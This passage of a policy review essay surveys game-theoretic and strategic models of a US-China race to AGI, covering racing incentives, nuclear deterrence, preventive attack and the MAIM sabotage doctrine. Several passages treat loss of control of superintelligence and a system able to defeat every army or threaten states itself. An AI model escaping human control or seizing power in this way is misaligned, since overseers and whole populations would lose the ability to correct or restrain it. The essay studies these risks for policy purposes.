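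Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One package of measures, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. In runs without an explosion, the strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap 93 per cent of the time, though this figure comes from only about 80 runs. In runs with an explosion under way, it prevented the gap less than 12 per cent of the time and otherwise delayed it by 1.3 years on average. Starting earlier raised the success rate to about 25 per cent. A milder package, which keeps the leader's products out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap in fewer than one in a hundred runs with an explosion, even at full strength.

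These results put a follower in a difficult position, because the measures work best before anyone can be sure they are necessary. Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. The United States uses denial against China, but China could not easily do the same in 2026 because the United States and its allies control the best chips.

A decisive economic advantage is also not enough to support the argument for racing. The report's opening pages call falling behind "essentially permanent", but Sytsma later grants that the advantage can in principle be contested and does not imply an ability to coerce anyone. A country a hundred times richer than its rival would have vast resources for coercion, but it might not be able to use them successfully.

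### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought argues that AGI could widen the lead of a country that already has a larger economy. American output is about eight times British output, and that ratio will stay the same if both economies grow at the same steady rate. AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on AI systems and robots, which would add to its labour and produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got larger, so the larger economy would grow faster than the smaller one. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

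In Forethought's simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches size *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*) at time *t*, where *k* is a constant. For example, two economies might start at sizes 60 and 40 and not trade or share technology. If time is measured in units such that the larger one would become infinite at time 1, it grows from 1.5 times the size of the smaller one at the start to twice its size at time 0.5, six times at 0.9, and about 51 times at 0.99. Real economies would reach physical limits long before becoming infinite, but by the time they did, the leader might produce nearly all of the world's output.

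If smaller economies trade freely with one another, they grow like one large economy, so a country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together have more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would bring the US share to about 70 per cent.

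No country is self-sufficient, least of all in chips. In a scenario from Forethought, cutting off trade temporarily reduces every country's output to a third of its normal level. No government would choose that at today's growth rates. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader could recover quickly, and it might get what it wanted just by threatening to stop trading.

Forethought finds a third objection much more convincing: technology spreads. AGI would supply vast amounts of thinking, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI services to German manufacturers, for example, and the AI would teach German workers to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban its own companies from making enormously profitable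 sales. Americans would end up poorer than they could have been, all to keep other countries even poorer.

Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort. Forethought thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would make it together, by extending their existing controls on chip exports to keep AGI from authoritarian countries. On this view, the main danger to China is that a bloc will exclude it, and the size of that danger depends at least as much on political choices as on who invents what first.

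An economic lead would be temporary if the leader reached the limits of technology and other countries eventually caught up. Expansion into space might make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. A country with 90 per cent of world output could use its lead to claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, and its rivals might never equal that share even after they matched its technology. Forethought leaves open whether they would try to stop it by force. A nuclear-armed rival that foresaw its own permanent decline would have reason to try.

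### Whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to turning a technological lead into domination. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence would probably get around them. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* also raises the possibility, for instance through cyberattacks beyond human ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could help locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that swarms of autonomous weapons could attack command posts unusually fast.

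The most thorough reply is James Fearon's chapter *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power, but nuclear weapons now make North Korea quite secure against invasion. America has thousands more warheads, yet it has not even been able to make North Korea stop building them.

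To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If the attacker had to destroy 100 launchers and had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, the chance that at least one survives would be about one in ten.

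The defender can also make its weapons harder to find or disable by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could put its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of American submarine hunters. A cyberattack on communications would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before they came back into use. Fearon cites Edward Geist, an analyst of nuclear strategy, who argues that combining data from so many sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, however intelligent the software.

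Perfect defence looks harder still. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can add more missiles or decoys. A state that feared losing its deterrent could also hide small nuclear devices in its rival's cities, much as smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon acknowledges that such responses would be dangerous. He thinks only highly effective mind control might defeat all of them, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among our five worst problems if AI had that capability.

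Fearon's argument is strong because hiding weapons is much easier than being certain of having found them all. It is weaker on timing, because submarines, new delivery systems and separate command networks take years to build, and an intelligence explosion might not leave that long. But the leader would have to build its sensors and interceptors in the same period and rely on them without a full test, so speed helps the leader only if its factories accelerate as much as its research does. A rival that begins to protect its forces before the explosion has the advantage.

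The argument also applies only to states that have nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear-armed ally. Fearon grants that AI could help its owner defeat a non-nuclear state, or take territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He thinks better surveillance and targeting would generally favour the defender, who can stay hidden while the attacker has to cross open ground. But China could find it easier to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan if it got such AI first.

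Deterrence does not preserve a state's influence either. A great power that lost the AI race but kept a secure arsenal could end up like North Korea, safe from conquest but with little influence on how the rest of the world develops. A government that fears invasion or forced regime change could tolerate this outcome, and so has good reason not to gamble on a race. The outcome is much less reassuring to a government that wants its values to shape the long-run future, because a rival that controlled most of the economy and the resources of space could determine that future without invading.

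### A rival one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the leader in AI would face a rival whose AI had also been improving, whereas arguments that a lead would be decisive often compare future AI with today's armies and economies. If AI capability were divided into numbered levels, a country at level 30 might easily dominate one still at level 15 but have no such power over one at level 29. There may be no single level that brings dominance to whoever reaches it first.

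In the Gulf War, Iraq was perhaps 20 to 30 years behind, which shows how large the gap might need to be. For a seven-month lead to equal 25 years of ordinary military progress, research would have to run at more than 40 times its usual speed. Factories would also have to produce the resulting weapons, and soldiers or robots would have to learn to use them, within those seven months. An intelligence explosion might speed up research that much, but production and training depend on an industrial base that is much harder to speed up.

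In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl argues that the competition is splitting into separate fields, and that a lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. American companies make the best models and control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, against about 10 per cent for Chinese companies. But Chinese companies could do better at spreading cheap, slightly less advanced models around the world and at putting AI into robots, vehicles and factories. Kahl thought this even more likely after the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. He expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in different parts of AI and neither wins outright.

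This describes the AI of early 2026 well, but it may not describe a world with AGI. AGI could by definition do the cognitive work in all these fields, including designing robots and running factories, so a large enough lead in models could spread to the fields where China is ahead. How quickly it spread would again depend on physical production, where China would start from a strong position.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to bring AI into the armed forces and the economy. Being first to AGI would not win those. Dan Wang, in the essay quoted by the Lowy Institute, wants the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and work out how companies and workers can use AI. Otherwise, he warns, China might do better once computing power is no longer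 the main bottleneck. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses history to argue that the spread of a technology through an economy matters more than its invention.

If adoption matters most, a country that reaches AGI a few months late has little reason to panic. But one country could still become dominant. In Sytsma's model, wide deployment is one of the ways a lead begins to reinforce itself, and the country that deploys the technology most widely need not be the one that invented it. The United States could reach AGI first, yet China could gain the self-reinforcing lead because its factories put the technology to use sooner.

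## How belief in a permanent loss changes the incentive to race

A government has to decide how fast to build AI before it can know whether a lead would bring lasting dominance, so it has to act on what it believes about losing. Game theorists have built several models of this decision. In these models, a belief that losing would be permanent lowers the value of coming second and removes the later rounds in which one state could punish another for cheating.

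### A game between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, presents one of the simplest models of the race. Two identical countries each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less on managing the risks. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives a smaller payoff *B* from adopting the AGI that the first has built.

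If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system or a war between great powers.

If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, and both mutual restraint and a mutual race are stable. Neither country gains by breaking mutual restraint alone. If its rival is accelerating, a country loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so it does better to accelerate and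 improve its odds.

Belief in a permanent loss enters through *B*. The following illustration uses invented numbers and slightly different rules from RAND's. A lone accelerator wins with probability 0.8, and otherwise the chances are even. Both states lose *D* if the winner accelerated, but not if the winner was cautious. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore raises a state's chance of winning by 0.3 and brings a 0.8 chance of losing *D*. It pays when

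0.3(*A* − *B*) > 0.8*D*

Winning is worth 100 in every column of this table, which shows what a state can expect to receive.

| | *B* = 80, *D* = 10 | *B* = 0, *D* = 10 | *B* = 0, *D* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| It accelerates alone | 88 | 72 | 32 |
| It holds back alone | 76 | 12 | −28 |
| Both accelerate | 80 | 40 | −10 |

If coming second is still worth 80, mutual restraint is stable, because a state that broke it would get 88 instead of 90. If coming second is worth nothing, a state that breaks restraint gets 72 instead of 50, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma even though the technology is no more dangerous. Restraint becomes stable again if the disaster is then made six times as bad. The threshold is a *D* of 37.5, so even a state that expects defeat to be total will hold back if it fears the disaster enough and trusts its rival to hold back too.

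How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on the values of *B* and *D*. If *B* is 80 and *D* is 10, the state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If *B* is 0 and *D* is 60, the threshold falls to one-half.

A race can start even if the belief is false and only one state holds it. Suppose coming second is actually worth 80 and *D* is 10, but one state thinks coming second is worth nothing. That state accelerates. Its rival judges the stakes correctly, but now gets 80 by accelerating and only 76 by holding back, so it accelerates too. Both end up with 80 when they could have had 90. Mateusz writes that a race for an unattainable advantage might end like the nuclear stand-off, with neither side able to dominate the other and both living with the risk of a hugely destructive war.

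### When there are no later rounds

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. This works if they care enough about the future and do not know which round will be the last. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would be a one-time event that ends the game.

In a second version of the model, the two countries play repeated rounds. In each round, both choose a pace, and there is some chance that one of them develops AGI. If neither does, both earn ordinary returns from their existing AI and play again. The countries might follow a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

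Suppose that *A* − *B* is 100, *c* is 10 and *x* is 0.2, and that ordinary returns are the same at either pace. In a single round, a country that accelerated alone would gain 30 and lose 10, so both would race. Under grim trigger, a country that cheats has better odds only if AGI arrives in the same round. After that, its rival accelerates too, the odds are even again, and both countries still lose the 10. If the chance of AGI is one in ten per round, cheating gains 3 on average and loses 10, so the agreement holds. The agreement collapses once the chance exceeds one in three. At one in two, for example, cheating gains 15 on average and loses 10.

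A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly concludes that an agreement between two countries to hold back lasts only while each still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses can make it last longer. An agreement is therefore hardest to keep when AGI seems close. If the winner's lead were only temporary, the game would continue after AGI, and the loser could still punish cheating.

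### Why a worse disaster may not deter

In the illustration, a worse disaster made restraint stable again. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it would not do so once a race was under way. The paper mathematically formalizes the "suicide region" described in the Lowy Institute essay.

In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability *π*, the AGI is safe and that state wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise, both states lose *D*. In a strict winner-takes-all race, a state that lets its rival go first gets nothing if the rival's AGI is safe and loses *D* if it is not. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice. The state will deploy once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is, even though deploying has a positive expected value only once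 *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

For example, let *I* be 10, *π* be 0.5 and *D* be 100. A state will deploy once the prize is worth 20, although deploying is a losing bet until the prize is worth 120. The suicide region is the range between these two values. Doubling *D* raises the upper value to 220 and leaves the lower one at 20, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. Tan's model also allows the loser to keep a share of the prize. With *D* at 100, that share would have to be about 45 per cent to eliminate the region.

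A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals *D* times the difference between the two chances of safety. Suppose the state in the example puts its own chance at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5. The premium is then 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy AGI even if the prize were worth nothing. Both states can believe that their own engineers are the safer ones, and the more they fear a disaster, the more this belief will hurry them.

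Tan's result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy. The state that waits still ends up in a world with AGI, and waiting does not make that AGI any safer. Tan acknowledges this difference from RAND's model, in which the countries choose before the race has begun. RAND's model produces the same result when a country's rival is certain to accelerate, because the country incurs *c* whatever it does. The size of the disaster can deter a state only if the state thinks its rival might hold back.

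### Enmity, luck and information

Real governments can also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster.

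A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is roughly what a government thinks if it expects permanent subjection. With two teams and *μ* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
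| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every row of the table. More teams usually make it more dangerous. With five teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams lack this information, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut its precautions.

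In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10, and 99 per cent when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety.

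Luck also changes how information affects safety. If states can see each other's capabilities, they may compete less on finding that they are far apart, or cut their precautions drastically on finding that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. Nobody knows how decisive a race to AGI would be, so it is hard to say whether governments should publish their progress.

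They also point out that enmity can be high either because two states are old rivals or because losing would do great harm. Two governments with no quarrel could therefore behave like bitter enemies if each thought that coming second was irreversible.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of a more ordinary problem, that each competitor bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan modelled three companies, not states, moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the companies take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

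If racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize eliminates over 90 per cent of the extra risk from racing. Removing the contest makes less difference if the companies first take full account of the danger they create. Averaged over the two possible orders of these changes, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk. Gan chose the companies' sensitivity to the prize so that they would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how sensitive companies must be to the prize to explain such a fast race, but it is not independent evidence that they are that sensitive.

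### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that each state would gain by breaking it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out when this would be true. In their model, two states choose to race or to pause. A victory won by racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while pausing removes this danger.

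A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1, the winner takes everything. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, can be greater than 1, in which case a catastrophe is worse than a victory is good. The variable *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. When *σ* is low, the more capable state almost always wins, and a little extra speed makes a large difference.

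Their formulas give the value of *C* at which two equally capable states would change their behaviour:

| | Stops if its rival stops | Stops even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state would stop on its own only if that ratio were almost nine. Between those two ratios, each state will stop if it trusts the other to stop. A pause is much easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller or the technology is more uncertain.

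Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* have been rising since 2023, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not that any government thinks a catastrophe would be worse than losing the race.

Models of competing companies give similar results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms race if the risk of disaster is low and may either race or hold back if it is intermediate. Evenly matched firms pause only if they have not gone too far beyond what safety research can handle; otherwise they race. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first. In both models, restraint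 depends on acting early and seeing what the other side is doing.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind racing and argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival.

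If transformative AI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, a state that races faces several dangers. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. If the project survived, its creators might lose control of a system able to defeat every army on Earth. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is most likely when the advantage would be decisive, because only extremely fast progress would stop other states from keeping up, and such progress would leave little time to work out how to control the system. A state that kept control would still face the danger of a coup.

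Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, the coordination game described above. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough, especially since the necessary data centres would be hard to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that fear of a rival's decisive advantage is as much a reason to cooperate as to race, because an agreement could also prevent that advantage.

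The argument's weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. That value is reasonable if winning brings little beyond safety and the dangers are severe. But a government that wants its own values to shape the future would gain much more from winning, and might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore more convincing when governments race out of fear rather than ambition.

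Another example in the same paper shows how much the decision to build superintelligence would depend on a government's confidence in its own engineers. In the example, the United States thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would change its decision only by reducing the chance that China builds to below 10 per cent. A government that put its own risk of losing control at 1 per cent would hold back only if it were more than 99 per cent sure that its rival was not building superintelligence.

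### Whether a large lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner replies to such warnings that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, because the follower could then win only by dropping every precaution. With a lead of 1, the leader can be completely safe.

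Under the assumptions of Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. A leader that spent a four-month lead entirely on safety research would then lower its chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 63 per cent, and a ten-month lead would lower it to about 45 per cent. These reductions are sizeable, but the leader would have to give up its whole lead to get them. The starting risk and the value of safety research in the model also come from one forecasting group's example.

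The follower may respond by taking more risks. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states race or both pause, but only 62 per cent if it pauses while the follower races. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses anyway and the follower races, so the less careful state has a 38 per cent chance of building superintelligence first. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related finding by Stafford and colleagues that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

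The belief that losing would be permanent raises enmity. If enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader in Armstrong's model needs twice the lead to be equally safe. Measures to hold a rival back could therefore defeat their own purpose if they convinced the rival that the leader meant to dominate it forever.

Katzke and Futerman add that a comfortable lead may be unstable, because a rival that sees no chance of winning has the strongest reason to attack the leader's project. The rival might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

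The leader may also have to worry about more than one follower. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could compete with the largest laboratories today, but a leader that stopped for long enough would have to watch more of them.

The reply is strongest when a state already has a large lead, can protect it, and would actually slow down. It is a much weaker reason to start a race to gain such a lead.

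### What the models assume and do not measure

None of these models measures what coming second would be worth. The modellers choose *B*, *W* or *e*, or leave the reader to choose, and changing that number can turn a stable agreement into a race. The probabilities of catastrophe come from surveys or illustrative scenarios. The models can show which beliefs would make racing rational, but not whether those beliefs are correct.

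They also treat a country as having one set of preferences. Companies build the technology, and their owners may gain from speed even when their country does not. Roussel and colleagues mention that American presidential elections come every four years, which favours quick results over long-term national interests. RAND's model also assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. In practice, one might be much more confident that it could control AGI, or less worried about coming second.

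Speed may not help. Abraham and colleagues note that hurrying could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slow the leader down, or that the follower might gain more by learning from the leader's work. Either outcome would weaken the incentive to race.

More basically, the models of RAND and of Roussel and colleagues omit the possibility that nobody wins. RAND assumes that one country will certainly develop AGI. In the moratorium model, a state can win even if both pause, so "pausing" means building superintelligence carefully. Mutual restraint between equal rivals therefore still leaves each with an even chance of coming second. In the illustration, when coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth nothing, each state expects 50 from mutual restraint. A government that prefers the present world to that gamble has reason to want an enforceable ban on building superintelligence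 at all, but these models do not include that choice.

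## Preventive attack, and promises that might remove the reason for it

A state that expects to lose the AI race could launch a preventive attack on its rival's programme, using force while it still has the strength to stop the rival from becoming more powerful later. Such an attack is more likely if the state expects its loss to be permanent and doubts any promise its rival makes about what will happen afterwards.

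### Why a rising state may be unable to buy peace

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states should usually be able to find a division of the stakes that leaves both better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fail. One reason is that states bluff about their strength and misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them would have no reason to keep it once it became stronger. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even if both states know everything about each other's strength and aims.

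In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that the states that start major wars are usually strong ones that expect a deep decline they cannot reverse, and would rather fight now than later from a weaker position. When there are many great powers, a declining state needs clear military superiority before it will take the risk. When there are only two, a declining state may attack even if it is only as strong as its rival.

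A small model shows when attacking pays. Two states divide something worth 1 in each period. Each period counts for a fraction *d* as much as the one before, so if *d* is 0.9, the whole future is worth 10. A war costs the attacker *c*, and the winner keeps everything from then on. If the threatened state attacks today, it wins with probability *p*, so attacking is worth

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*

If it waits, its chance of winning a war falls by *D* for good. The most its rival can offer today is everything in dispute, which is worth 1. From tomorrow, the rival needs to offer only what the weakened state could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

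1 + *d*[(*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*]

Attacking is better than waiting when

*p* + *dD*/(1 − *d*) > 1 + (1 − *d*)*c*

This assumes that the weakened state could still gain something by fighting. If it could not, its rival can offer it nothing from tomorrow. The expression in square brackets then counts as zero, and attacking pays if it is worth more than 1. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.9, the model gives these results:

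| | Attacking today | Waiting, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 0.05, *c* = 3 | 2 | 2.35 | Peace |
| *D* = 0.4, *c* = 3 | 2 | 1 | War |
| *D* = 0.4, *c* = 50 | −45 | 1 | Peace |

A bargain is possible only when the loss of power is small. In the last row, though, the harm from war is five times the value of everything in dispute for the whole future, roughly what a nuclear war might cause, so no loss of power makes war worthwhile.

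The factor *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 9 here, reflects the permanence of the loss. The state counts the loss of power nine times over because it would suffer from it in every later period. If the loss lasted only five periods or fewer, the two states could avoid war even with *D* at 0.4 and *c* at 3. The threatened state would take everything today, accept getting nothing while it was weak, and then bargain at full strength again. If the loss lasted six periods or more, it would attack.

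The rising state could prevent the war in the second row by conceding everything today and about 11 per cent of the stakes in every later period, and it would still do far better than by fighting. But once its rival was too weak to fight, it would have no reason to keep making these concessions. Both states know this in advance, so a promise to make them cannot prevent the war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

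The best-known account of how this might work with AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They distinguish two advantages that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would let it overcome nuclear deterrence as well and subject every other state to its will.

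Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage the leading state's superintelligence project before it was finished, because their survival could be threatened by that state if it kept control of the AI, or by the AI itself if it didn't. They argue that no state, knowing this, would try for a monopoly. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

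Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible attacks in order of escalation. A state would begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage, for instance by coercing an insider into tampering with training data or by making chips fail more often. If that was not enough, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with malicious software. The next steps would be missile strikes on data centres, which they consider probably unnecessary, and finally a wider conflict.

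This threat would keep the peace only if rivals could see how far a project had progressed, damage it, agree roughly on what would provoke an attack, and keep the attack from growing into a larger war, but each of these conditions is in doubt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would be easy, since a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But stolen messages may not show how powerful a system will be. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI often work exactly the same way. An inspector could therefore find a data centre and still not know whether it threatened anyone.

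Hendrycks and colleagues point out that no country can defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Putting one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr disagree that the targets are within reach. Mazarr restates their objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The two groups of writers have different targets in mind, and sabotage is more likely to work against one giant government project in the desert than against many companies with data centres in many places.

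An attack also has to achieve more than a short delay. David Abecassis writes in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that there must be some level of AI progress that states can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it must prevent the more dangerous systems that would follow.

In the model above, the value of an attack depends heavily on how long it delays the rival's breakthrough. Suppose a state now gets half of what is in dispute and would get nothing after the breakthrough. Postponing the breakthrough by one period is worth 0.45 to the state, and postponing it forever is worth 4.5. If the state would lose 3 by attacking, the attack would have to postpone the breakthrough by at least 11 periods to be worthwhile. If it would lose only 0.2 in a covert operation, a delay of one period would be enough. A frightened government therefore has more reason to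 sabotage a project repeatedly, at a small loss each time, than to start a war over it.

The threshold for attacking is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, in which thousands of copies of an AI system design their successors without human help. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja repeat this concern in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and argue that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it began this kind of research. But AI has been taking over research gradually, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible. If so, no single day may stand out as the time to attack.

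Finally, an attack might not stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means, and to build data centres far from cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better protection against hackers and saboteurs could make matters worse, because only the threat of missile strikes would then remain. Mazarr thinks that without a clear threshold, each side would watch the other's AI programme with near paranoia. He also thinks the comparison with the nuclear stand-off is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side constantly threatens to strike first.

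MAIM therefore has a problem that better spying would not solve. A threat to attack a data centre will not stop anyone from racing if governments expect the attack to end in nuclear war, because they will not believe the threat. They will believe it if they expect the attack to stay small, but then they may also carry it out.

### How likely an attack is

Researchers still disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack over AGI is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash develop a framework of the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and apply it to AGI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette and Demelash's view of the likelihood at the low end of the range and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

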